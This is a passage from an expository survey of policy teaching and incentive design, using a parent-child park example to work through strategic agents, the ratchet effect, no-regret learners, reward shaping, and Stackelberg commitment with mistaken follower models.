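The parents could find by trial how large a reward their child needed because the child responded to each offer as if no other would follow. The child also planned perfectly and treated a snack like any other reward. Real agents break all of these assumptions, and some violations cause the designer more trouble than others. An agent who looks ahead can hold out for a larger reward, and a person who dislikes being paid may do less of what the designer wants than they did without payment.

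### Holding out for a better offer

Suppose the child knows how its parents search. They start by offering 1 on the road, the middle of their range from 0 to 2. If the child goes to the park anyway, they will offer 1.5 the next day. Once the child accepts an offer, they never change it.

With a payment of 1, the walk home is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 = 1.71 at the school gate, which is 0.36 more than the park. With a payment of 1.5, it is worth 2.16, or 0.81 more than the park. A child who accepts at once gains 0.36 every afternoon. A child who refuses gains nothing today and 0.81 on every afternoon after that. Let w be the weight that the child gives to tomorrow's gains relative to today's. (The discount factor γ = 0.9 applies only to steps within one afternoon.) Refusing pays if

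w · 0.81 / (1 − w) > 0.36 / (1 − w)

which means that w must exceed 0.44. A child who values tomorrow even half as much as today will therefore turn down an offer that it would like to accept. If it is patient enough, it will also turn down the next one:

| Offer on the road | Child's gain per afternoon | Next offer if it refuses | Child refuses if w exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 1.5 | 0.444 |
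| 1.5 | 0.81 | 1.75 | 0.783 |
| 1.75 | 1.035 | 1.875 | 0.902 |

A child with w = 0.9 refuses twice and accepts 1.75. The present value of this payment is 1.575, nearly three times the 0.54 that would have been enough for a myopic child. The parents also wrongly conclude that the threshold lies between 1.5 and 1.75, when it is 0.6. They permanently discard every reward function that conflicts with a refusal, so they have discarded the true one.

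### What a patient agent will settle for

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report that a forward-looking agent eventually adopts the target behaviour if it is patient enough. Their result covers a special case in which the designer cares only whether the target behaviour occurs, regardless of the incentives required, and the agent prefers every change the designer might make to no change. Zhang and Parkes add that the behaviour must be "teachable", meaning that the designer can produce it with the incentives available.

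A designer who runs out of guesses gives up, and then the incentives stop. Suppose the parents can offer at most 1.5 on the road. A child who has already refused 1 knows that the parents will have nothing left to try if it refuses again. It would rather have 0.81 every afternoon than nothing, so it accepts 1.5. On a map with one choice, the child needs no special patience to do this. On a larger map, a lie may not make the designer run out of guesses until several rounds later, and an agent who cares little about those rounds might lie anyway.

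The result doesn't take into account how much the designer pays. In the example, the child gets its parents to pay as much as they can afford. This is no loss to parents who want the child home whatever they have to pay, within their budget. But if they gain 3 when the child gets home, as before, a payment of 1.5 leaves them with 2.43 − 1.35 = 1.08 per afternoon, compared with 1.87 for a payment of 0.625. Zhang and colleagues' result therefore lets a designer drop the assumption of myopia only if it doesn't mind spending its whole budget.

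The parents could try to get by with a smaller reward by announcing a smaller budget. If the child believes that they will never offer more than 1, it has no reason to refuse 1 in the hope of more. But to keep their word, the parents would have to let a child whose true threshold is 1.4 go to the park all year.

### The ratchet effect

Parents punish the child for accepting an offer if they then search for a lower one, but not if they keep the first offer it accepts. Earlier, the searching parents offered 1, which the child accepted, then 0.5, which it refused, and then 0.75. Suppose they plan one more offer and will keep it if the child accepts. If the child accepts 0.75, the last offer will be 0.625, which gives it a gain of 0.0225 per afternoon. If it refuses 0.75, the last offer will be 0.875, which gives it 0.2475. By refusing, the child gives up 0.135 today but makes its gain on every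 later afternoon eleven times as large, so it refuses if w is above 0.375.

Economists call this the ratchet effect, and studied it long before anyone studied policy teaching. In *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985) consider a central planner who sets a production scheme, observes how much a firm produces and revises the scheme. The firm produces less than it could, because high output today would bring a more demanding scheme tomorrow. The planner cannot commit to a rule for revising the scheme, so it cannot credibly promise to ignore what it learns. Freixas and colleagues show that the planner may do best to pay more for extra output than would be optimal in a single period, so that the firm reveals what it can do. Parents in the same position might also have to overpay for a while to find out what their child can do.

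*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1985) studies a two-period setting in which a principal sees an agent's results, but not its ability or effort, and updates the incentives after the first period. Whatever scheme the principal offers in the first period, there is no equilibrium in which agents of different ability all produce different results. Many of them perform the same, so the principal learns only a range of abilities. In active indirect elicitation, by contrast, the designer treats every policy it observes as truthful evidence of the agent's reward.

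When there is a single target policy, Zhang and Parkes have the designer stop at the first offer that works. This protects the designer from the ratchet effect, but an agent can still hold out for a better offer.

### Smaller steps

Sellers face the same problem in reverse, since a buyer refuses offers in order to bring the price down. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) is motivated by exchanges for online advertising space, where a website often has only one bidder and earns whatever price it can get that bidder to accept. The same advertiser may return thousands of times a day.

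A seller might set prices with a standard learning algorithm that keeps its regret low. Regret is the difference between what the seller earned and what the best fixed price would have earned in hindsight, given the buyer's responses. If the buyer accepts only very low prices, the algorithm learns that higher prices earn nothing and settles on a very low one. The buyer then pays almost nothing, but the seller's regret is small because no higher price would have sold anything. Algorithms with lower regret reach this point sooner. Amin and colleagues therefore define strategic regret as the difference between the seller's revenue and what the best fixed price would have earned from a buyer who never lied.

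Halving the range, as the parents do, is especially easy to exploit. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) points out that a buyer who lies once can push the price below half of what the good is worth to them. Similarly, after one false refusal of 1, the parents never offer less than 1 again.

The remedy that Amin and colleagues propose is to change the price in small steps. Their seller starts with the highest possible price and reduces it slightly after every refusal, so a lie earns the buyer only a slightly better price. The parents would start near 0 and add a fixed step k after each refusal. Refusing an offer of x costs the child 0.9 · (x − 0.6) today and gains it 0.9 · k on each later afternoon, so it holds out until the offer reaches

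x = 0.6 + k · w / (1 − w)

For w = 0.9, the child adds nine steps to its true price. With steps of 0.05, it accepts 1.05 after 20 afternoons in the park. With steps of 0.01, it accepts 0.69 after 68 afternoons.

If the parents lose 1 when the child is in the park and the school year has 190 afternoons, their total for the year is about 234 with the larger steps and 160 with the smaller ones. They would get 291 if they announced an offer of 1 in September and never changed it, because the child would gain nothing by refusing and would accept on the first day. Amin and colleagues cite earlier work with a similar conclusion, that a seller who knows how buyers' values are distributed cannot gain by basing prices on a buyer's past choices if the buyer looks ahead. The parents experiment because they don't know whether 1 is enough.

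How much a seller must lose depends on the buyer's patience. Amin and colleagues measure patience by the buyer's horizon, the sum of the weights the buyer gives to each round. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the horizon approaches 10 rounds. When the buyer's value for the good is fixed, a seller who changes the price in small steps loses at most on the order of the horizon times √T over T rounds. In this example, if the good is worth 0.5 to the buyer, the exact bound is about 2,070 out of a possible 5,000 after 10,000 rounds, and about 20,700 out of 500,000 after a million. No algorithm can keep the loss below the order of the horizon itself, so against a buyer who doesn't discount at all, every seller loses a constant share of its revenue. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020), a survey, reports the same obstacle and describes mechanisms that limit how often a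 buyer gains by lying.

Zhang and colleagues' result requires a patient agent, while Amin and colleagues' requires an impatient one. The requirements differ because the first result is about whether the designer gets the behaviour, and the second is about how much the designer must offer for it. A patient agent is unwilling to let the incentives end, so the designer gets the behaviour, but it is also willing to wait for better terms, so the designer has to offer more.

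### Reacting slowly

The child also holds out because its parents react overnight. Suppose they keep each offer for ten school days and raise it only if the child has refused it on all ten. By refusing 1, the child now loses two weeks of gains. If w is 0.9, it gives the next two weeks a weight of 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 relative to these two. This is below 0.444, so the child accepts 1 on the first day, as an impatient child would. If w is 0.95, the weight is 0.60 and the child holds out. The parents would have to keep each offer for at least 16 school days to make it accept 1.

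*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) turns this into a general principle for agents who discount the future. The principal should react as little as possible to what the agent does, for example by collecting responses in batches and acting on them late. The agent then gains little by deviating far from its best immediate response. The principal can treat any remaining deviations as errors in its data and use a learning algorithm that tolerates them.

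When the buyer's value changes at random from round to round, Amin and colleagues use a related method that alternates trial periods with periods of fixed prices. The buyer has no reason to lie while the price is fixed, because its answers then don't affect later prices. It can gain by lying during the trials, but this means giving up purchases it wants, and it gives up more the longer the trials last.

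*Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) studies a principal who sees only her own rewards, not the agent's actions or rewards. In every round the agent also learns something private, which it may misreport. The principal first uses delays to make the agent nearly myopic. She then estimates its reward functions with a procedure like a binary search, and finally chooses incentives that leave a margin for errors in her estimates. Over T rounds, her total loss compared with the best she could have done against a myopic agent grows roughly in proportion to √T, so her average loss per round shrinks towards zero. As far as Wu and colleagues know, this was the first method with such a guarantee in a setting this general.

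Delay works only if the agent discounts the future, and it slows down the search. At ten days per offer, seven rounds would take 70 of the parents' 190 afternoons. Zhang and Parkes counted rounds because each round was one observation of an agent with no reason to lie. With a strategic agent, the designer needs longer rounds to get the same information.

A shop that sees each customer only once doesn't have this problem, because a customer who will never return gains nothing by waiting for a discount. Its difficulty is that customers differ. *Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Adversarial Agent Arrivals* (Liu, Maiti and colleagues, 2025) considers a principal who meets agents of several unknown types in the worst possible order. If the principal knows nothing in advance about how they respond, its regret, which is its total shortfall against the best incentive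 in hindsight, grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Its average shortfall per round therefore doesn't shrink to zero. The principal can do much better if it knows what each type would choose under each incentive, or if the agents' responses change smoothly as the incentive changes.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

If an agent hasn't worked out its best policy, the designer doesn't need to worry about such manoeuvres, but may have to offer more reward, because small differences in reward are hard to notice. Suppose the child doesn't plan and learns from experience which route it likes better. Its regret is how much more total reward it would have received by always taking the better route. For many learning algorithms, regret over T afternoons grows at most in proportion to √T. If the bound is exactly √T, the child's regret after 190 afternoons is at most about 13.8.

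If the parents pay 1 on the road, the child loses 0.36 for every afternoon in the park. It can spend at most 13.8 / 0.36 ≈ 38 afternoons there and must go home on at least 152. If they pay 0.61, the near-minimal amount from the linear program, the child loses only 0.009 per afternoon in the park. The bound then allows it to go to the park every school day for more than 12,000 afternoons, or 65 school years. The smallest incentives that work on a perfect planner may therefore have no useful effect on a learner.

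Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, work out how much a mediator must pay to steer several learners who play a game repeatedly. They assume only that each learner's average regret goes to zero. The mediator watches the play and may pay the learners but not fine them.

One example is a version of the stag hunt. Two hunters do best if they hunt a stag together, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, so each may prefer to catch a hare. Hunting the stag together and each catching a hare are both equilibria, and learners who begin near the hare equilibrium tend to stay there. The mediator pays each hunter a small bonus for hunting the stag, and compensates a hunter whose partner doesn't turn up. Hunting the stag then becomes each hunter's best choice whatever the other does. As both learn to hunt the stag, the mediator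 pays less compensation. The idea comes from k-implementation, where the designer can also keep agents in an equilibrium by promising payments it never has to make.

No fixed total budget is enough. Roughly speaking, a no-regret learner's total regret may grow with the number of rounds, so in a long enough game it can pass up any fixed sum and still count as a no-regret learner. But the total payment can grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average payment approaches zero. When each player makes a single choice per round, both the average payment and the average distance from the target shrink like T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds, ignoring constants that depend on the game. This gives 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after 100 million.

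The results are worse in games with several moves if the mediator sees only the moves the players make, and not what they would have done at points the game didn't reach. Steering is then impossible in some games if the payment in any one round has a fixed cap. It becomes possible if the cap can grow with T, but the rate falls to T^(−1/8), which takes 100 million rounds to reach 0.1. Zhang and Parkes assume that the designer observes the agent's whole policy, and these rates suggest how much that assumption can help.

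Zhang, Farina and colleagues also let the mediator recommend actions. Recommendations greatly widen the range of outcomes the mediator can reach, and it needs them to steer players to some equilibria in which players choose at random. If the mediator sees the players' full strategies, it can compute the best equilibrium while steering them towards it, at a rate of T^(−1/6).

Payments can fall to zero in these games only because the target is an equilibrium. The child's walk home is not an equilibrium, so the child goes back to the park once the present value of the payment falls below 0.54 and the child has had time to notice, no matter how long the child has been walking home.

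A designer who knows something about how the agents learn can rely on more than this general guarantee. In *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, Huang, Thoma and colleagues assume that each agent's next policy depends only on the current policies and the rewards, including those the designer adds. The designer doesn't know the exact learning rule, so it chooses incentives based on how the agents have responded so far, and weighs the result against the cost of the incentives. Unlike Zhang and Parkes's designer, which has to infer what the agents want, this one has to infer how they learn.

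### Rewards for agents that plan badly

An agent may also fail to plan because it doesn't look far enough ahead. Suppose the grandparents are visiting, so home is worth 2 to the child. The walk home is now worth 0.81 × 2 = 1.62 and the park 1.35, so a perfect planner would go home without an incentive. A child who looks only one step ahead sees a reward of 0 on the road and 1.5 at the park, so it goes to the park and ends up worse off. No snack at home will change this, because the child doesn't look that far ahead.

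The parents can help with the same loan as before, giving the child 1.8 on the road and taking back 2 at home. A perfect planner would take the road with or without this potential-based shaping, but the short-sighted child takes it now because it sees 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 there.

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010), Jonathan Sorg, Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis consider a designer choosing a reward for an artificial agent. The designer can give an agent without limitations the designer's own reward, but an agent that searches only a few steps ahead or has a faulty model of the world may behave better, by the designer's standard, with a different reward. In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards For Policy Gradient Methods* (2018), Zheng, Oh and Singh call an internal reward of this kind optimal if an agent that learns from it does as well as possible by the external reward, which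 defines the task. Earlier researchers had learned such rewards for agents that plan by looking ahead, and Zheng and colleagues extend the idea to agents that adjust their policy directly.

These designers set the agent's entire reward, but their work also applies to policy teaching, where the right Δ depends on how the agent plans as well as on what it wants. For example, a designer who assumes perfect planning would never offer the loan.

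Falk Lieder and colleagues applied the idea to people in *Cognitive prostheses for goal achievement* (2019). People often put off a task because it is unpleasant now and benefits them only later. Lieder and colleagues used a computer to calculate the long-run value of each available step and showed it to people as points, so that the step with the best consequences also looked best immediately. Because the points came from potential-based shaping, they didn't change which plan was best. In four experiments, ranging from abstract planning puzzles to more realistic work, people who saw the points made better decisions and procrastinated less. The results contradict the assumption that people plan perfectly but support the assumption that they respond to added rewards. Points are also more practical than rewards such as snacks because they are easier to take back.

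### Schedules that bias people's choices

Lieder and colleagues used people's limited planning to help them, but other experiments have used it to push people towards a choice that is no better for them. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan had people choose 100 times between two options, either of which might give a reward. An algorithm controlled when rewards were available, but had to assign exactly 25 to each option. It was designed to make people choose one particular option as often as possible.

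Dezfouli and colleagues first trained a neural network to imitate how people choose in this task, then trained the algorithm against the imitation and tested it on people. The participants chose the target option about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for an even split. Because they saw only the rewards of the option they chose, the algorithm could reward the target when they tried it and place the other option's rewards on trials where they were unlikely to pick it. In another task, people had to press a button for one symbol but not for another. An algorithm that controlled the order of the symbols raised the number of mistakes by almost a quarter.

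Ohad Dan and Yonatan Loewenstein had proposed the choice task for a competition in "choice engineering", with the same limit of 25 rewards per option. Researchers submitted reward schedules, some based on mathematical models of learning and others on psychological rules of thumb, and the organisers tested them on people. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), by Dan, Ori Plonsky and Loewenstein, reports that a schedule based on a mathematical model produced the strongest bias. This suggests that such models are now good enough to help steer people in simple tasks.

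In both projects, the designer changes only the timing of the rewards. A planner who knew the schedule would take every reward and show no lasting preference for either option. The bias therefore comes from how people learn, and someone who inferred their preferences from their choices would wrongly conclude that they liked the target option. The stakes were low, and choosing between two boxes 100 times is very different from spending an afternoon as a child or pursuing a career. Still, a designer with a good model of how people learn can influence them more with a given budget than would be possible if they were perfect planners.

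### Payments that backfire

All the agents so far want a reward more when it is larger. Under Zhang and Parkes's assumption of additivity, paying for an action can never make the agent less inclined to take it. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested this in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000). They gave 160 students at the University of Haifa a test with 50 questions and a flat fee for taking part. A quarter of the students got nothing more, and the others also got a payment for each correct answer:

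| Payment per correct answer | Average number of correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 28.4 |
| 0.1 shekels | 23.1 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 |

In a second experiment, 180 pupils went door to door in pairs to collect for charity, and a very small payment reduced the amount they collected. Unpaid pairs collected about 239 shekels on average. Pairs who were paid 1% of what they collected, from a separate fund, averaged 154 shekels, and pairs who were paid 10% averaged 219.

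In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where some parents picked up their children late. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, roughly three dollars, for arriving more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals at those centres roughly doubled over the following weeks, with no such change at the other four. Parents kept coming late even after the fine was dropped. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine turned an obligation to the teachers into a service with a price, or showed parents that nothing worse would happen to them.

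Payment can weaken a person's own motivation, which psychologists call crowding out, and they have long disputed how common this is. Deci, Koestner and Ryan combined 128 experiments in 1999 and found that people who expected a tangible reward for an interesting task were less likely to continue it voluntarily afterwards, while praise had the opposite effect. Cameron, Banko and Pierce replied in 2001 with an analysis of 145 studies. They found that rewards reduced motivation only under some conditions, mainly for tasks that people already enjoyed, and increased interest in dull tasks.

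This dispute matters to a designer because policy teaching usually concerns behaviour that the agent would not choose by itself. In Gneezy and Rustichini's studies, the Haifa students were already answering questions, the pupils were already collecting donations, and most parents were already punctual, so there was a good deal of existing motivation that incentives could weaken. A child who goes to the park every afternoon has less motivation for the desired behaviour to begin with. Zhang and Parkes's main definition also excludes the fine, because it is a punishment, but would allow the small payments.

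Where crowding out occurs, it raises the payment needed. Suppose the child likes being at home less once its parents pay it to go there, so that home is worth 0.4 to it instead of 1. The payment on the road must then exceed 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 1.14, not 0.6. An offer of 1, which would have been more than enough without crowding out, now fails. If the parents withdraw the offer, the effect may persist, as it did at the day-care centres, leaving the child liking home less than it did before they offered to pay.

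Crowding out therefore undermines both additivity and the stability of rewards, which active indirect elicitation depends on. If an offer changes the agent's reward function, the designer's list of inequalities may have no solution, or its solutions may describe rewards the child no longer has. A designer who suspects this has a reason to make few trial offers and to avoid very small ones.

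## Steering by acting in the same environment

Instead of paying their child to come home, parents can lock the park gate on some afternoons. The child's rewards stay the same, but the child now has to consider that the gate may be locked. This is shared-action influence, in which one party influences another by acting in an environment where both of them act.

### Leader and follower

In the standard model, a leader commits to a policy, and a follower who knows that policy chooses the best response to it. The leader's fixed policy is part of the follower's environment, so if the leader's actions depend only on the current state, the follower faces an ordinary MDP. Game theorists call this model a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed a firm that could commit to its output before its competitor chose.

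Suppose the parents commit to locking the gate with probability p and leave each day's decision to chance. The child knows p but not the day's outcome, and as before, it gets nothing if it finds the gate locked. At the school gate, the park is then worth (1 − p) · 1.35 and the walk home is still worth 0.81. The child goes home if

(1 − p) · 1.35 < 0.81

which means that p must exceed 0.4.

The parents need to commit because they would have no reason to lock the gate if the child reliably went home. Suppose the trouble of locking it reduces their payoff by 0.1. As before, they gain 3 when the child gets home and lose 1 when it is in the park, which at the school gate is a gain of 2.43 or a loss of 0.9. If parents and child choose at the same time, both randomise in the only equilibrium. The parents lock the gate on 40% of afternoons, the child heads for the park on one afternoon in nine, and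 the parents get 2.06 on average. If the parents commit to locking just over 40% of the time, the child always goes home and they get 2.39. They lock about as often in both cases, but when they commit, the child knows they will keep locking and has no reason to test them.

A leader may even gain by committing to an action that would otherwise be a mistake. Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games*, give a standard example, with the leader's payoff first:

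| | Follower chooses left | Follower chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader chooses down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so without commitment the follower expects up and chooses left, and the leader gets 1. If the leader commits to down, the follower chooses right and the leader gets 2. The leader does best by committing to a fair coin toss between up and down. The follower is then indifferent between left and right, and if it chooses right, the leader gets 2.5 on average.

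The last step assumes that an indifferent follower does what the leader wants. Researchers often assume this because otherwise there may be no best policy. The parents, for instance, could always save a little more trouble by moving p closer to 0.4. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, show that a leader who can commit to a randomised strategy in a finite game does at least as well as in the equilibria of the same game without commitment. Letchford and colleagues list airport security, the assignment of air marshals to flights and Coast Guard patrols among the practical uses of such calculations. In each, an attacker can study the schedule but can't predict the day's draw.

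The leader is usually the same party throughout, but it can vary by state. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers games in which a rule selects the leader in each state. Once the rule is fixed, one can analyse each state as its own small leader-follower game. The paper concentrates on followers who respond myopically and whose responses everyone knows in advance. Zhang and Parkes made a similar assumption about their agent.

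### A follower with a wrong model

A leader has to predict how the follower will respond, and a follower with mistaken beliefs may not choose the response that is actually best. Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues (2017) study this problem in *Multi-View Decision Processes*. In their model, two parties act in the same environment and have the same reward function. The leader knows the correct transition probabilities, P₁, while the follower believes P₂, which may be wrong. The leader also knows P₂. It commits to a policy, and the follower chooses the response that would be best if P₂ were true.

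If the child has a wrong model of the gate, steering it can become harder or even impossible. Suppose the child believes that it can climb a locked gate half the time, although it never can. It then expects to get in on half of the afternoons when the gate is locked, so it values the park at (1 − p/2) · 1.35. The parents now have to lock the gate with a probability above 0.8. If the child believes that it can climb the gate 70% of the time, it values the park at no less than 0.7 · 1.35 = 0.945, even when the gate is always locked. This is more than 0.81, so no locking policy sends the child home.

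Dimitrakakis and colleagues measure this power over another party's expectations with a quantity they call influence. In state s, the leader's influence is

I(s) = max over a, a′ and b of ‖P(· | s, a, b) − P(· | s, a′, b)‖₁

Here a and a′ are two actions of the leader, b is an action of the follower, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each next state. Influence is 0 if the leader's choice makes no difference and 2 if it can change the outcome completely. Using P₁ gives the leader's actual influence, while using P₂ gives the influence the follower believes the leader has.

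At the school gate, the parents' actual influence is 2, because a child heading for the park certainly gets in if the gate is open and certainly doesn't if it is locked. The child's behaviour depends on their perceived influence, and the required locking probability works out at 0.8 divided by that number:

| What the child believes about a locked gate | Perceived influence | Locking probability needed |
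|---|---|---|
| It can never climb it | 2 | above 0.4 |
| It can climb it half the time | 1 | above 0.8 |
| It can climb it 70% of the time | 0.6 | no probability is enough |

Unlike the parents and child so far, the two parties in Dimitrakakis and colleagues' setting want the same thing, but the leader may still have to steer. Suppose the parents care only about their child's own rewards, and the town already locks the park gate at random on 60% of afternoons. The park is really worth 0.4 × 1.35 = 0.54 to the child, and going home is worth 0.81, so the child would be better off going home. But a child who expects to climb the gate half the time when it is locked values the park at 0.7 × 1.35 = 0.945 and goes there. If the parents have a padlock of their own, they can commit to using it on more than half of the afternoons when the town leaves the gate open. The gate is then locked on more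 than 80% of afternoons, and the child goes home. The padlock only makes the park worse, but it helps the child because the child overestimates the park's value.

The parents have to commit here, too. If the child reached an open gate, parents who share its rewards would want to let it in. A child who knew this would ignore the padlock.

### What a leader loses by ignoring the error

Parents who assumed that the child knew it couldn't climb would expect it to go home and leave the padlock in the drawer. The child would then get 0.54 instead of 0.81. Dimitrakakis and colleagues call the policy that overlooks the follower's error naive. They prove that it can never do better than the best steering policy, which can never do better than the best that two parties with correct models could do together. These three values are 0.54, 0.81 and 0.81 with the child who believes it succeeds half the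 time. They are 0.54, 0.54 and 0.81 with the child who believes it succeeds 70% of the time, because steering fails.

They also bound how much the naive leader can lose. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss compared with the joint optimum is at most

2 · ‖P₁ − P₂‖₁ / (1 − γ)²

where ‖P₁ − P₂‖₁ is the largest difference between the two models' predictions for any state and any pair of actions. One can see where the formula comes from by switching models twice. For any fixed pair of policies, a difference between the models changes the expected total by at most the size of that difference divided by (1 − γ)². The follower's actual response looks at least as good to it as the response the leader hoped for. To turn this into a statement about reality, one moves from the true model to the follower's and back, and pays the price each time.

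The bound is very loose. At γ = 0.95, the discount factor in the simulations of Dimitrakakis and colleagues, it is 800 times the difference between the models. (A copy of the paper on a Harvard website has an extra factor of γ in the numerator, which gives 760 instead of 800.) But with rewards of at most 1, no policy's total reward can exceed 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20. The bound is therefore informative only when the difference is below 0.025, which means that the two models never differ by more than 1.25 percentage points of probability. In the padlock example, γ is 0.9, the difference is 1 and rewards go up to 1.5, so the bound is 300, while the actual loss is 0.27.

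A second bound replaces the difference between the models with the difference between the response the leader wanted and the one it got, weighted by the follower's influence. This improves the bound when the follower's beliefs are quite wrong but its response is close to what the leader wanted. The bound still multiplies the weighted difference by γ / (1 − γ)², which is 380 at γ = 0.95.

Neither bound shows that the leader gains anything from knowing the follower's model. Dimitrakakis and colleagues therefore give a condition under which the leader can certainly improve on the naive policy. The leader works out its best policy assuming that the follower will stick to its mistaken response. It then mixes this policy with the naive one, giving the new policy as much weight as it can without changing the follower's response. The guaranteed gain is larger if the follower strongly prefers its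 response to the alternatives, and if the leader's change of policy has a large real effect but the follower perceives only a small one. Low perceived influence therefore helps a leader who wants to work around the follower's behaviour, although it hinders one who wants to change it, as the parents do.

The model treats the follower's error as permanent, but a child who believed it could climb the gate would find out otherwise after a few afternoons. Dimitrakakis and colleagues say that a human follower may not be a planner, and they present the best response as the eventual result of the follower adapting to the leader. This fits a little awkwardly with a permanent error, since a follower with enough experience to find its best response would often have enough to correct its model too. The assumption is easier to accept for rare events such as car accidents, which few people experience often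 enough to learn their true frequency.

### Commitments that depend on the past

In an MDP, an optimal policy can depend on the current state alone, but a leader's best commitment may also depend on what the follower did earlier. Vorobeychik and Singh published a proof that a leader can always do as well with a policy based only on the current state, then withdrew it when Vincent Conitzer sent them a three-state counterexample (*Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games (Corrected Version)*, 2012).

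The counterexample can be illustrated with a family. On the way home, the child can ring a neighbour's doorbell and run off, which gives the child a reward of 0.1 and the parents −10 for the embarrassment. In the evening, the parents can cancel television, which gives the child −10 and the parents 0. The evening is the same state whether or not the child rang the bell, so parents whose policy depends only on the state must treat every evening alike. Ringing the bell then can't affect the child's evening, so the child rings it. If the parents instead commit to cancelling television only after the bell has rung, the child compares a gain of 0.1 with a later loss of 0.9 × 10 = 9 and walks past. Increasing the embarrassment makes the policy without memory arbitrarily bad for the parents.

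The parents could add the neighbour's complaint to the description of the state, but then the number of states grows with everything they might want to remember. Vorobeychik and Singh show that this problem does not arise if leader and follower have the same rewards, discount factor and transition probabilities. The two can then follow the best joint plan, since neither has a reason to deviate from it. In a multi-view decision process, the agents share rewards but not models, and Dimitrakakis and colleagues give an example in which the best policy again depends on the states visited earlier.

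### Why the best commitment is hard to compute

When both parties choose only once, a leader can find the best commitment quickly by solving a linear program for each of the follower's actions. Letchford and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard in games with several states, whether the leader's policy can use only the current state or also a fixed number of past steps. In their proof, the leader has to declare each of many statements true or false, and can do well only if the declarations satisfy every condition on a list. A leader who can't remember which condition is being tested has to give the same answer about a statement every time, so finding a good policy means solving the Boolean satisfiability problem, which is known to be NP-hard.

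That argument doesn't apply to a leader with unlimited memory, but such a leader still faces the knapsack problem, as a designer with a budget does. Letchford and colleagues let the follower either walk away and lose W or enter a stage where chance picks one of several items. The leader can commit to a threat for each item. With a threat for item i, the leader gains p_i on average and the follower loses w_i. Without one, neither gains or loses anything from that item. The follower walks away if it would lose more than W in total from the threats. Choosing the best threats therefore means solving a knapsack problem with capacity W. Any two-player stochastic game can be rewritten as a multi-view decision process, so planning in these processes is NP-hard too.

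The leader's payoff can also depend on whether and when it can send signals. Suppose the follower can take a sure 1 or go on to a second stage, where both parties get nothing unless they choose the same option. One option gives the leader 2 and the follower almost nothing, and the other gives the follower 2 and the leader nothing. Letchford and colleagues show that without signals the leader gets nothing. With signals, the leader can commit to tossing a coin to pick the option, weighted slightly in the follower's favour, and announcing the result once the follower has reached the second stage. The follower then expects slightly more than 1 from going on, and the leader gets almost 1. Announcing the result before the follower's first choice would not work, because the follower would take the sure 1 whenever the coin favoured the leader.

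Letchford and colleagues solve the problem approximately for a leader with both unlimited memory and signals, but leave open whether this case is NP-hard. In *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation*, Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2023) gave an efficient method for games in which the parties take turns and can coordinate through signals.

### Working backwards with two models

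Dimitrakakis and colleagues settle for an approximate method. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards, keeping two values for every state, one calculated with the leader's model and one with the follower's. In each state, it considers every action b that the leader might want from the follower and solves a linear program for the leader's probabilities π(a|s):

maximise Σ π(a|s) · Q₁(s, a, b)

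subject to Σ π(a|s) · Q₂(s, a, b) ≥ Σ π(a|s) · Q₂(s, a, b′), for every other action b′

The sums run over the leader's actions. Q₁ is the value of a pair of actions under the true model, and Q₂ is its value under the follower's model. The constraint ensures that b is the follower's best response under its own model, while the objective maximizes value under the true model. The algorithm keeps the best of these solutions and moves one step back. Yılmaz and colleagues' method for paying an agent whose model is wrong has the same structure, with payments in place of the leader's actions.

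In the example of the parents with the padlock, one program finds a way to get the child onto the road. Any padlock probability of at least 0.5 works (the constraint allows a tie), and the result has a value of 0.81. The other program finds the best arrangement if the child goes to the park, which is to leave the padlock off, with a value of 0.54. The algorithm chooses the first. With 100 steps, 20 states and 5 follower actions, it would solve 10,000 small programs of this kind, which is easy for a computer.

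The tradeoff for this speed is that the algorithm cannot find commitments that depend on the past. In the doorbell example, it would compute what happens in the evening before what happens in the afternoon and use one rule for all evenings, so it would never find the threat to cancel television only after the bell has rung. Over an unlimited horizon, the policies it finds may also keep changing from step to step without converging.

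Other researchers let the leader learn its commitment by trial and error. *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022) turns the leader's problem into a partially observable MDP (POMDP), an MDP whose decision-maker doesn't see the full state. Each episode includes a phase in which the followers adapt to the leader's policy, and the best memoryless policy in the POMDP is also the leader's best commitment. *Oracles & Followers* (2022) shows that learning can fail if the leader doesn't see this adaptation because the followers jump straight to their best response. In the family's case, if the child stopped coming to the gate as soon as the parents began locking it, the parents would never see the lock have any effect and might conclude that it was a waste of effort.

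### Simulated drivers and foragers

Dimitrakakis and colleagues tested their algorithm in what they call intervention games, in which an AI system and a human control something together. The human can override the AI but incurs a penalty, which represents the effort of intervening. The AI is the leader and has the correct model.

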